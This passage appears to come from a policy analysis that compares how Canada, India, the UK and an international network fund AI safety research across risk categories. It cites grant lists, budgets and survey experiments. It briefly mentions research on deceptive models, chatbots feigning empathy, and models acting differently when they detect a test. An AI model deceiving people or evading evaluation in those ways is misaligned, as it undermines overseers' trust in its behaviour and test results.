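| June 2025 | Taylor | Detecting foreign disinformation campaigns | Societal resilience | – |
| | Bagheri | False information in the data behind search engines and chatbots | Societal resilience | General or other |
| | Bengio | Finding the hidden reasons for a model's answers | Alignment | – |
| | Park | Explicit content and leaked personal data from generative models | General or other | Societal resilience |
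| | Hadfield | Debate as a way to improve AI agents' reasoning about norms | Alignment | – |
| | Gidel | Automated attacks that find weaknesses in language models | General or other | – |
| | Aspuru-Guzik | Safety of self-driving chemistry laboratories | Societal resilience | CBRN |
| | Khomh | Safety tests for AI in robots, coding and driverless cars | General or other | Societal resilience |
| | Cheung | Software engineers' control over AI coding tools | Alignment | Societal resilience |
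| | McIlraith | Formal rules for AI agents' behaviour | Alignment | – |
| November 2025 | Bagheri and Grossman | Fake evidence in court | Societal resilience | – |
| | Seyyed-Kalantari and Ogbuokiri | Bias against speakers of Nigerian Pidgin | General or other | Societal resilience |
| February 2026 | Jin; Kong; Kahn; Jiang | Four Alignment Project awards | Alignment | – |
| March 2026 | Godbout | Correcting misinformation and teaching AI literacy | Societal resilience | – |
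| | Lemieux | Indigenous communities' governance of AI | Societal resilience | General or other |
| | Possnig | Voting methods for steering a model's values | Alignment | – |
| | Sevi | Persuasion by chatbots over repeated conversations | Societal resilience | – |
| | Ratto | Models that take account of social norms and institutions | Alignment | General or other |
| | Perla | Certifying AI for professional roles | Societal resilience | General or other |
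| | Inzlicht | Chatbots that feign empathy in healthcare | Societal resilience | Alignment |
| | Wynes | Safeguards against AI persuasion in public consultations | Societal resilience | – |

The chemistry project comes closest to CBRN. Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing a safety system for laboratories that run experiments by themselves. It includes a recorder like an aircraft's black box, AI agents that watch for danger and a digital copy of the laboratory to monitor conditions. The system might also stop someone from making a nerve agent, but CIFAR's description mentions only safety risks in general. The project therefore counts as societal resilience, like the British project on AI in high-hazard workplaces.

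Inzlicht's project has "deceptive alignment" in its title, but it studies a problem for a health service, namely patients trusting a chatbot too much and medical judgement suffering.

| Category | Projects | Lowest to highest count | Approximate sum | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 0 | 0–1 | – | 0% |
| Cyber misuse | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Alignment | 10 | 8–11 | C$1.3m | 32% |
| Societal resilience | 10 | 5–14 | C$1.75m | 43% |
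| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| General or other | 4 | 1–8 | C$1.0m | 25% |

For these sums, the eight projects of March 2026 are assumed to have shared C$1 million equally. Without the four Alignment Project awards, which the British figures already include, alignment falls to 19% of the money and societal resilience rises to 51%.

These shares depend heavily on how CIFAR worded its calls. For the March round, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, and six of the eight winners count as societal resilience. The February round was for alignment only. The June 2025 round funded four projects on alignment, three on societal resilience and three under "general or other".

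The shares could also change a lot, because the 24 projects account for about 15% of the C$27 million and just over two-thirds of the agreement's term remained in March 2026. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that in early 2025 the programme's directors planned to begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A year later, one of the programme's Alignment Project awards went to research on deceptive models, so the programme's scope had already widened.

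Several of the Canadian societal projects should produce clear numbers. In one, Semra Sevi's team will survey a representative sample of voters in several waves. Some voters will talk to the same chatbot repeatedly and others only once, so the team can measure whether familiarity makes people easier to persuade.

The bias studied in the project that CIFAR funds with Canada's International Development Research Centre is measurable too. More than 140 million people speak Nigerian Pidgin, and language models often mistake it for offensive language. The team will build the first bias and safety tests for it. To use invented figures, if a content filter blocks 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 10% of the same messages in Pidgin, Pidgin speakers are five times as likely to be censored. That score is as clear as a cyber test's, so difficulty of measurement is a poor explanation for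 AISI's avoidance of bias.

### India's 13 projects

India's projects come from the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme. The government chose eight in October 2024 from more than 2,000 proposals, according to News On AIR (2024), and five more in October 2025 from over 400, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

| Year | Theme | Projects | Category | Could also be |
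|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Machine unlearning | 1 | General or other | – |
| 2024 | Synthetic data generation | 1 | General or other | – |
| 2024 | Bias mitigation | 1 | General or other | Societal resilience |
| 2024 | Ethical AI frameworks | 1 | General or other | – |
| 2024 | Privacy-enhancing tools | 1 | General or other | Societal resilience |
| 2024 | Explainable AI | 1 | General or other | Alignment |
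| 2024 | AI governance testing | 1 | General or other | – |
| 2024 | Algorithm auditing tools | 1 | General or other | – |
| 2025 | Deepfake detection | 3 | Societal resilience | General or other |
| 2025 | Bias mitigation | 1 | General or other | Societal resilience |
| 2025 | Penetration testing and evaluation | 1 | General or other | Cyber misuse |

Machine unlearning means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. A developer could use it to remove a patient's medical record or instructions for making a toxin. The title *Machine Unlearning in Generative Foundation Models* (CDO Magazine, 2024) doesn't show which use the researchers had in mind. The hosts NDTV names in the 2024 round include a defence institute, but no theme in that round concerns weapons or cyber attack.

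Rediff's *IndiaAI* names the hosts of the 2025 projects. One deepfake team pairs an engineering institute with the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh, so its tool is probably meant partly for checking evidence. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In a programme for trustworthy AI, that system is more likely to be an AI model than a computer network, so the penetration testing project counts as general.

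That leaves three projects on societal resilience, ten under "general or other" and none in the remaining four categories. The split is lopsided because the common rules put bias and privacy under "general or other" when the harm falls on individuals. If both counted as societal resilience instead, India would have six projects on societal resilience and seven under "general or other". The same change in Canada would move two projects, giving 12 on societal resilience, ten on alignment and two under "general or other".

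India's government largely determined how its grants would be divided among risks by choosing eight themes before anyone applied. In 2024 it selected one project for each theme. None of the themes obviously covered screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

The announcements of India's projects do not give the size of the awards, so the projects cannot be weighted by money. The IndiaAI Mission as a whole has ₹10,371.92 crore (more than $1 billion) over five years, according to Tech Observer. That total also covers computing capacity and home-grown models, so it does not show how much goes to the safety projects.

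### The international network and its $11 million

Ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. India is not a member. At the meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million from three governments and three private funders for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI.

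| Donor | Pledge in US dollars | Counted for one year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8m for one fiscal year | $3.8m |
| Knight Foundation | $3m | $3m |
| South Korea, through its institute's programme | $1.8m a year for four years | $1.8m |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42m a year | $1.42m |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI companies and philanthropies | $1m | $1m |
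| Omidyar Network | $0.25m | $0.25m |
| Total | | $11.27m |

The announced figure is right only if it includes a single year of the Korean and Australian pledges. With all four years of the Korean pledge, the total is $16.67 million, and South Korea becomes the largest donor. USAID's $3.8 million was for safe and responsible AI in poorer countries generally, with synthetic content as one of several uses. The United States closed USAID in 2025, and it is unclear how much of the money the agency had spent by then. Without the USAID money, the first-year total is about $7.5 million.

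The Korean and Australian pledges are small compared with AISI's budget, and neither is the budget of that country's institute. CSIRO, not the Australian institute, made the Australian pledge.

The Department of Commerce's announcement named donors but no projects, so readers can't tell from it how the money was spent. The Canadian project on fake court evidence and India's three deepfake detectors would fit well under the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. But neither government was among the donors, and both paid for their projects through their own programmes.

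Most of the Department of Commerce's examples of harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images, count as "general or other" under the common rules. Experts from the US, the UK and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre led the network's first joint test, which also did not cover catastrophic risks. It tested one of Meta's models on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.

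In the same announcement, the United States set up its own taskforce, with the defence department and the National Security Agency, to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks. Governments can share research on deepfakes far more easily than research on pathogens, so a joint programme will tend to focus less on catastrophic risks than its members do on their own.

The network has since moved away from particular harms and now works on the methods behind AI tests, as the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with AISI as coordinator. Members met in San Diego that month to agree on good practice for automated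 tests (NIST, 2026), and the network has published a document on best practice. All of this work falls under "general or other", like most of AISI's own work on testing methods.

### Institutes or governments?

The Canadian grants fund research on courts, voters and dialects, which suggests that a focus on CBRN and cyber comes from particular governments rather than being inherent to AI institutes. But AISI's grant lists also contain no CBRN projects, although it has a Chem Bio team, so a topic's absence from a grant list is weak evidence about an institute's priorities. Canada's National Research Council could be doing CBRN work that doesn't appear in any list.

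The treatment of bias is better evidence of the governments' influence. The British and American governments both turned away from the subject in early 2025, but that November the Canadian programme devoted one of its two largest grants to it. All three countries had an institute, so the exclusion must have come from the governments. The Canadian institute's account of its purpose, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, likewise lists synthetic content, impersonation and fraud first, ahead of dangerous systems and the loss of human oversight.

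The Canadian government's choices in 2026 look more like those of the other governments, with C$2 million for cyber defence and C$150 million for LawZero. I suspect this is largely because attacks on government computers and alarming behaviour by AI agents put the same pressure on ministers everywhere, whatever remit they first gave their institute.

Small budgets make it harder to compare institutes' priorities by their spending. A CIFAR grant of C$100,000 supports up to two junior researchers for a year, which is enough for a survey or a new benchmark but not for a laboratory trial with volunteers. An institute with a tenth of AISI's money may leave biology to AISI because it can't afford the work, even if it thinks the danger is grave. It can also use AISI's results. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic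 Development Canada, 2026) sets out a partnership in which the two countries will share sensitive findings through Five Eyes, their intelligence network with the US, Australia and New Zealand.

India's list is less useful for this question because the government chose the projects as part of a programme to develop the country's AI industry. The list shows that a government can define AI safety almost entirely as fairness, privacy and protection from fakes. It doesn't show whether an institute with expert staff would have done the same. For Canada, a list of the National Research Council's projects would be more informative than another round of CIFAR grants, because the government chooses those projects itself.

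## Does spending on one risk displace spending on another?

No British programme on bias, work or misinformation can be shown to have lost money to CBRN or cyber research when ministers narrowed AISI's remit in February 2025. The programme that ministers named as the proper home for work on bias ended five weeks later, but its end date had been set by 2023. The share of AISI's grants going to societal risks fell steeply, mainly because a large alignment fund was added. The streetlight effect, the tendency to study what is easy to measure, explains only part of this record because alignment is hard to measure.

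### Who holds the worry and who rejects it

In *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI's effects on society, called for AISI to have a wider remit. Ministers narrowed the remit nine months later. After speaking to dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, the institute concluded that current methods favour some risks over others and are particularly bad at assessing harm to minority communities. It also argued that safety depends on where people use a system, so testing GPT-4 reveals little about an app built on it. It wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and to study ordinary systems as well as the most advanced ones.

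When the remit was narrowed, Michael Birtwistle of the same institute said the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called it a downgrade of ethics in AI development. Both were discussing the remit and did not claim that money had moved from one risk to another.

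Other critics of the change had different objections. The AI Now Institute feared that superficial checks in the name of security would let unsafe models pass as safe. Its statement did not mention bias. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster AI adoption, thought AISI already paid too much attention to "narrow AI risk" and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute", according to ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025).

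An older form of the worry is about attention. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, quotes their editorial and disputes it. The House of Lords also warned that fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The Lords' list of near-term risks included cyber attacks as well as disinformation, so more money for cyber tests would address part of their concern but none of Birtwistle's.

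One reply to the critics is that somebody else does the excluded work. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, told Parliament that his department dealt with bias "in other places". A second reply, which the AI Security Institute also uses, is that governments should pay for what only they can do, such as tests that need secret knowledge.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that companies concentrate on performance and on safety problems that could embarrass them, so the public needs independent research as a counterweight. If governments should fund research that nobody else will, that principle covers some research on bias as well as research on nerve agents. How much it covers depends on what universities and research councils already pay for.

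A third reply is that concern about one danger does not reduce concern about another. Experiments support this, at least for the public.

### What the Hoes and Gilardi experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about human extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

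Each experiment had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

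Participants then rated possible outcomes on numerical scales. The first experiment, in February 2024, asked 3,000 Americans what AI was capable of causing. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

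The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so "significant" means that a result passed the usual 5% threshold after a correction for the number tested.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
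| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction and generally did not make them less worried about immediate harms. In February, the headlines slightly increased concern about immediate harms. People in the June study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

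The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance (corrected P = 0.051). The larger June study did not replicate it. The June result and its P-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely among Americans. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so a small distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

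These results about attention are weak evidence about budgets. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A manager with a fixed £60 million has to take an extra £6 million for cyber tests from something else. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines, whereas ministers and officials hear about these risks for years, often from people who want funding.

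*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and expertise are affected. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social harms less visible.

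The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in a University of Zurich press release. An experiment that gave officials a fixed sum to divide after a briefing on one risk would come much closer to testing crowding out.

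### Did any programme lose money?

Kyle said his department dealt with bias through its work on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and fair to use) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He gave no budget for the assurance work, and spending on the Challenge is easier to trace.

The department launched the challenge in 2023 with Innovate UK, a public funder of business research. Four winners received up to £130,000 each and more than £465,000 in total, according to DSIT's *AI Fairness Innovation Challenge winners announced*. They studied bias in university teaching, finance, hospital care and recruitment. Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2023) required projects to start by 1 May 2024 and end by 31 March 2025.

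When Kyle pointed Parliament to the programme on 24 February 2025, it had five weeks left to run. His use of the present tense ("we're supporting") was accurate, but his statement did not indicate that the funding was about to stop. The challenge ended in March as planned. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published that December, calls the results a strong foundation for future work but does not name a successor fund. In the same report, two regulators that had supported the challenge, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, said their work on AI would continue. That work will help people who suffer discrimination, but it does not replace research grants.

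The department also gave King's College London, one of the winners, a £37,040 contract for the last three months, according to DSIT's *Fairness Innovation Challenge KCL* (2025). The contract ended on the same day as the rest of the funding, and it is unclear whether it was extra money.

This is weak evidence for the absolute version of crowding out. Innovate UK published the end date 16 months before the renaming, so the narrower remit cannot have caused the funding to end. Ministers could still have decided in 2025 against a second round, but there is no sign that they had ever planned one. Even if the government had moved all £465,000 to AISI, the institute's 2025/26 budget would have grown by only 0.7%.

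Responsible AI UK is a much larger programme, with £35 million from UKRI. It was still making awards in January 2026, almost a year after the renaming, when it gave close to £200,000 to 11 projects, according to RAI UK (2026). One examines how AI affects the gender pay gap, and another looks at extremist images and the AI tools that moderate them. The average award was about £18,000, less than a sixth of the average in the Fairness Innovation Challenge. By then the programme had put over £17 million into projects. There seems to be no public breakdown by year to show whether its spending rose or fell after February 2025.

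| Programme | Subject | Up to February 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Bias | Over £465,000 awarded | Ended in March 2025 on schedule; no successor named |
| Responsible AI UK | Bias, work, public services, online harm | Part of £35m; no annual figures | Still making small awards in January 2026 |
| AISI's Systemic Safety Grants | Services, work, disinformation | Up to £8.5m promised | About £4m awarded; no second phase found |
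| AISI's Human Influence team | Manipulation and persuasion | No separate budget | Still publishing in June 2026 |
| AI Economics Institute | Jobs, productivity, living standards | Did not exist | £23m over three years |

Research on work gained funding through the AI Economics Institute. In June 2026 the government said that Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, would chair the institute (DSIT, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*).

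Research on misinformation and manipulation also continued at the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2026 the institute released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask, in five languages and in text and speech.

The most likely absolute loss is still the missing second phase of the Systemic Safety Grants, which was worth at least £4.5 million, nearly ten times the value of the whole Fairness Innovation Challenge. There is no record of where that money went.

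### Did the societal share fall?

In AISI's grants, spending on other risks substantially displaced spending on societal resilience and systemic risk (in the UK sense). These received about 75% of the money in the first programme but about 12% across all three programmes, if the Challenge Fund divided its money equally among its priorities.

Some of the Alignment Project's £27 million came from companies, charities and other governments. The societal share is 18% if the British government contributed £14.5 million and 23% if it contributed £9.5 million. Even if the government had contributed nothing to the project, the Challenge Fund would still have reduced the share from 75% to 47%. The share stayed level only if the Challenge Fund gave far more to societal research than its priorities suggest and the public contribution to the Alignment Project was small.

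So other risks probably did displace societal risks as a share of the grants, although the comparison exaggerates the fall because it starts from a programme that AISI designed to fill gaps. The societal share of AISI's own research posts barely changed.

Nobody can calculate the share across the whole government. UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion directly on AI from 2026 to 2030, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of its six priorities but has no stated budget. 1% of the £1.6 billion is £4 million a year, as much as the entire first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants. A decision within UKRI could therefore easily outweigh all the changes to societal research at AISI.

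UKRI also pays for researchers from the BRAID programme to work inside government departments and at Ofcom, the communications regulator. They study subjects such as public trust in AI-generated information. A count of AISI's staff and grants would not include this societal research.

### What else £60 million could have bought

For 2026/27, AISI's planned budget of £60 million was equal to any one of the following:

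- about 129 programmes the size of the Fairness Innovation Challenge;
- 15 rounds of the Systemic Safety Grants at £4 million each;
- the whole of Responsible AI UK, with £25 million to spare;
- two new laboratories at Oxford and University College London for cheaper and more reliable AI, which will share up to £60 million over their lifetime, according to DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*;
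- about seven months of an established safety regulator, at the £100 million a year that the Ada Lovelace Institute gives as the least such systems typically cost.

Small changes to AISI's budget are more informative than large ones, because nobody was proposing to close AISI and spend the money on fairness grants. One per cent of the £60 million is £600,000, which would pay for another Fairness Innovation Challenge with money left over. CBRN and cyber tests therefore did not make research on bias unaffordable. The government could have kept a programme of that size going with almost no effect on AISI's other work, so ministers' preferences better explain its absence.

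Another £4 million round of systemic grants would have expanded AISI's societal programme but taken 7% of the institute's annual budget, so AISI would probably have had to leave posts empty or run fewer tests.

The £120 million from the October 2026 Budget relaxes that limit. It adds £30 million a year for four years, enough for AISI to fund the same £4 million round each year and have £26 million more for everything else. A fixed budget will therefore no longer be the reason if spending on societal research stays flat.

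It is harder to say what would have happened to the £120 million if AISI had not received it. techUK, which represents technology companies, asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the Budget. It also asked for more public contracts for British AI firms, and got both. No group seems to have lobbied as successfully for research into bias.

Spending on AI risks may well compete mainly with spending on promoting AI, which receives more than any of the five risks. In June 2026 the government announced more than £200 million to help companies adopt AI and train workers, according to DSIT. One scheme in that package, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers, got £100 million, more than four times the additional money for the AI Economics Institute. Money withheld from cyber tests might therefore have gone to promoting AI rather than to a study of hospital software.

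### Does the money follow ease of measurement?

The next table ranks the five categories by ease of measurement and by funding, where 1 is the easiest to measure or the best funded.

The ranking by ease of measurement is a judgement. Cyber misuse comes first because its tests have a clear pass or fail. CBRN comes second because it has question sets and marked protocols, although the best studies need a laboratory. Societal resilience is third because persuasion is easy to measure but loss of public trust is not. Alignment is fourth because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and systemic risk is last because it involves many institutions.

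| Category | Ease of measurement | AISI's three grant programmes | EU tender | October 2026 Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 1 | 4= | 1 | 2 |
| CBRN | 2 | 4= | 2= | 1 |
| Societal resilience | 3 | 2 | 4= | 4 |
| Alignment | 4 | 1 | 2= | 3 |
| Systemic risk (UK sense) | 5 | 3 | 4= | 5 |
| Rank correlation with ease | – | −0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The Budget column favours the streetlight explanation because it includes all the biosecurity money under CBRN and all the cyber defence money under cyber misuse, although much of both may not belong there. It also includes the new unit for incidents with AI agents under alignment and the AI Economics Institute under societal resilience. The EU column includes the lot for sociotechnical risks under systemic risks.

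A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The Budget and the tender fit the streetlight explanation fairly well, but AISI's grants go against it. Ranking societal resilience above CBRN is defensible because surveys are cheap, and it changes the three figures to −0.41, 0.53 and 0.50. None of this is strong evidence, because with only five categories, a random order would produce a correlation of 0.80 or more about once in 15 attempts.

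The Budget and the tender would also show much the same order if funders allocated money by severity. Alignment and bias are a better test of whether funding follows severity or ease of measurement, because the two criteria would rank them differently.

The people who fund alignment work consider misalignment a grave risk, and it is hard to measure. Alignment received most of the AI Security Institute's (AISI) grant money and as much as CBRN in the EU tender. AISI says it funds this kind of work because solutions are lacking. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* explains that AI's abilities are growing much faster than the means of keeping them safe.

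Bias, by contrast, is a less catastrophic harm that researchers can measure well. In one Fairness Innovation Challenge project, the company Coefficient Systems and its partner wrote CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. They asked nine language models to rank the CVs for four jobs, and repeated each ranking 200 times. The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources job and men for a software engineering job.

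The team summarised the results as a disparate impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by another's. In a hypothetical case where a model ranks applicants with one set of names first 10% of the time and those with another set first 16% of the time, the ratio is about 0.63. Like the planned Canadian tests for Nigerian Pidgin, this method gives a clear score, so difficulty of measurement does not explain why ministers excluded bias.

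The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument suggests a narrower streetlight effect, which these two cases don't rule out. The CV test measures a model, but whether a biased ranking keeps anyone from getting a job depends on the employer, the recruiter and how far they trust the software. Denis Newman-Griffis, who leads one of the Responsible AI UK projects, says that current ways of measuring AI often miss its real effect on people. In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still asking governments to define successful AI governance and fund shared ways of measuring it, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

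On this view, institutes favour whatever they can study by examining a model, whether or not the result is precise. That fits the money for cyber, CBRN and alignment, and the smaller sums for hospitals and workplaces. It fits less well with AISI's surveys of voters and with the Systemic Safety Grants, which excluded research on models. The explanation was also fitted to spending that was already known, so it needs to be tested on future grants.

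### Other explanations

Ministers' choices explain AISI's treatment of bias better than measurement does. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the change brought AISI "into line with public expectations" of such a body, but his letter cites no survey. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments considered bias, misinformation and job losses among the most pressing risks of AI, though the researchers did not ask which of these risks a security institute should study.

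Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the change as Britain aligning with American priorities. The timing is suggestive, because both countries refused to sign an international statement on AI at a Paris summit in the week of the renaming. But Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did, and it said it refused to sign because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The article also claims that both institutes now work only on security risks. That is wrong for AISI, whose research agenda still includes societal resilience and human influence.

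Division of labour between public bodies explains some of the gaps at AISI. This explanation fits jobs well, because they have their own institute, and fits the subjects that Responsible AI UK covers reasonably well. It looked convincing for bias for five weeks. Fortune (2025) asked the government at the time who would now monitor bias in AI, and had received no answer by publication. It also pointed out that AISI had recently invited grant applications on bias, the subject it was now giving up.

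The incidents of 2026 probably helped raise cyber spending. Shortly before the Budget, flaws in the PHP programming language took 32 government services offline, according to LBC. The Straits Times also linked the new money to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These events showed that the danger was real, which is a better reason to spend than ease of measurement. They came too late to explain what ministers did in February 2025, and the Cyber Shield predates the PHP flaws.

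Outside donations account for part of alignment's lead. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project was never available for research on hospitals or courts, so it lowered the societal share of the grants without reducing the money for societal research. But such gifts also take up staff time. AISI paid its own researchers to sift and improve alignment proposals, and no budget line shows what they would otherwise have worked on.
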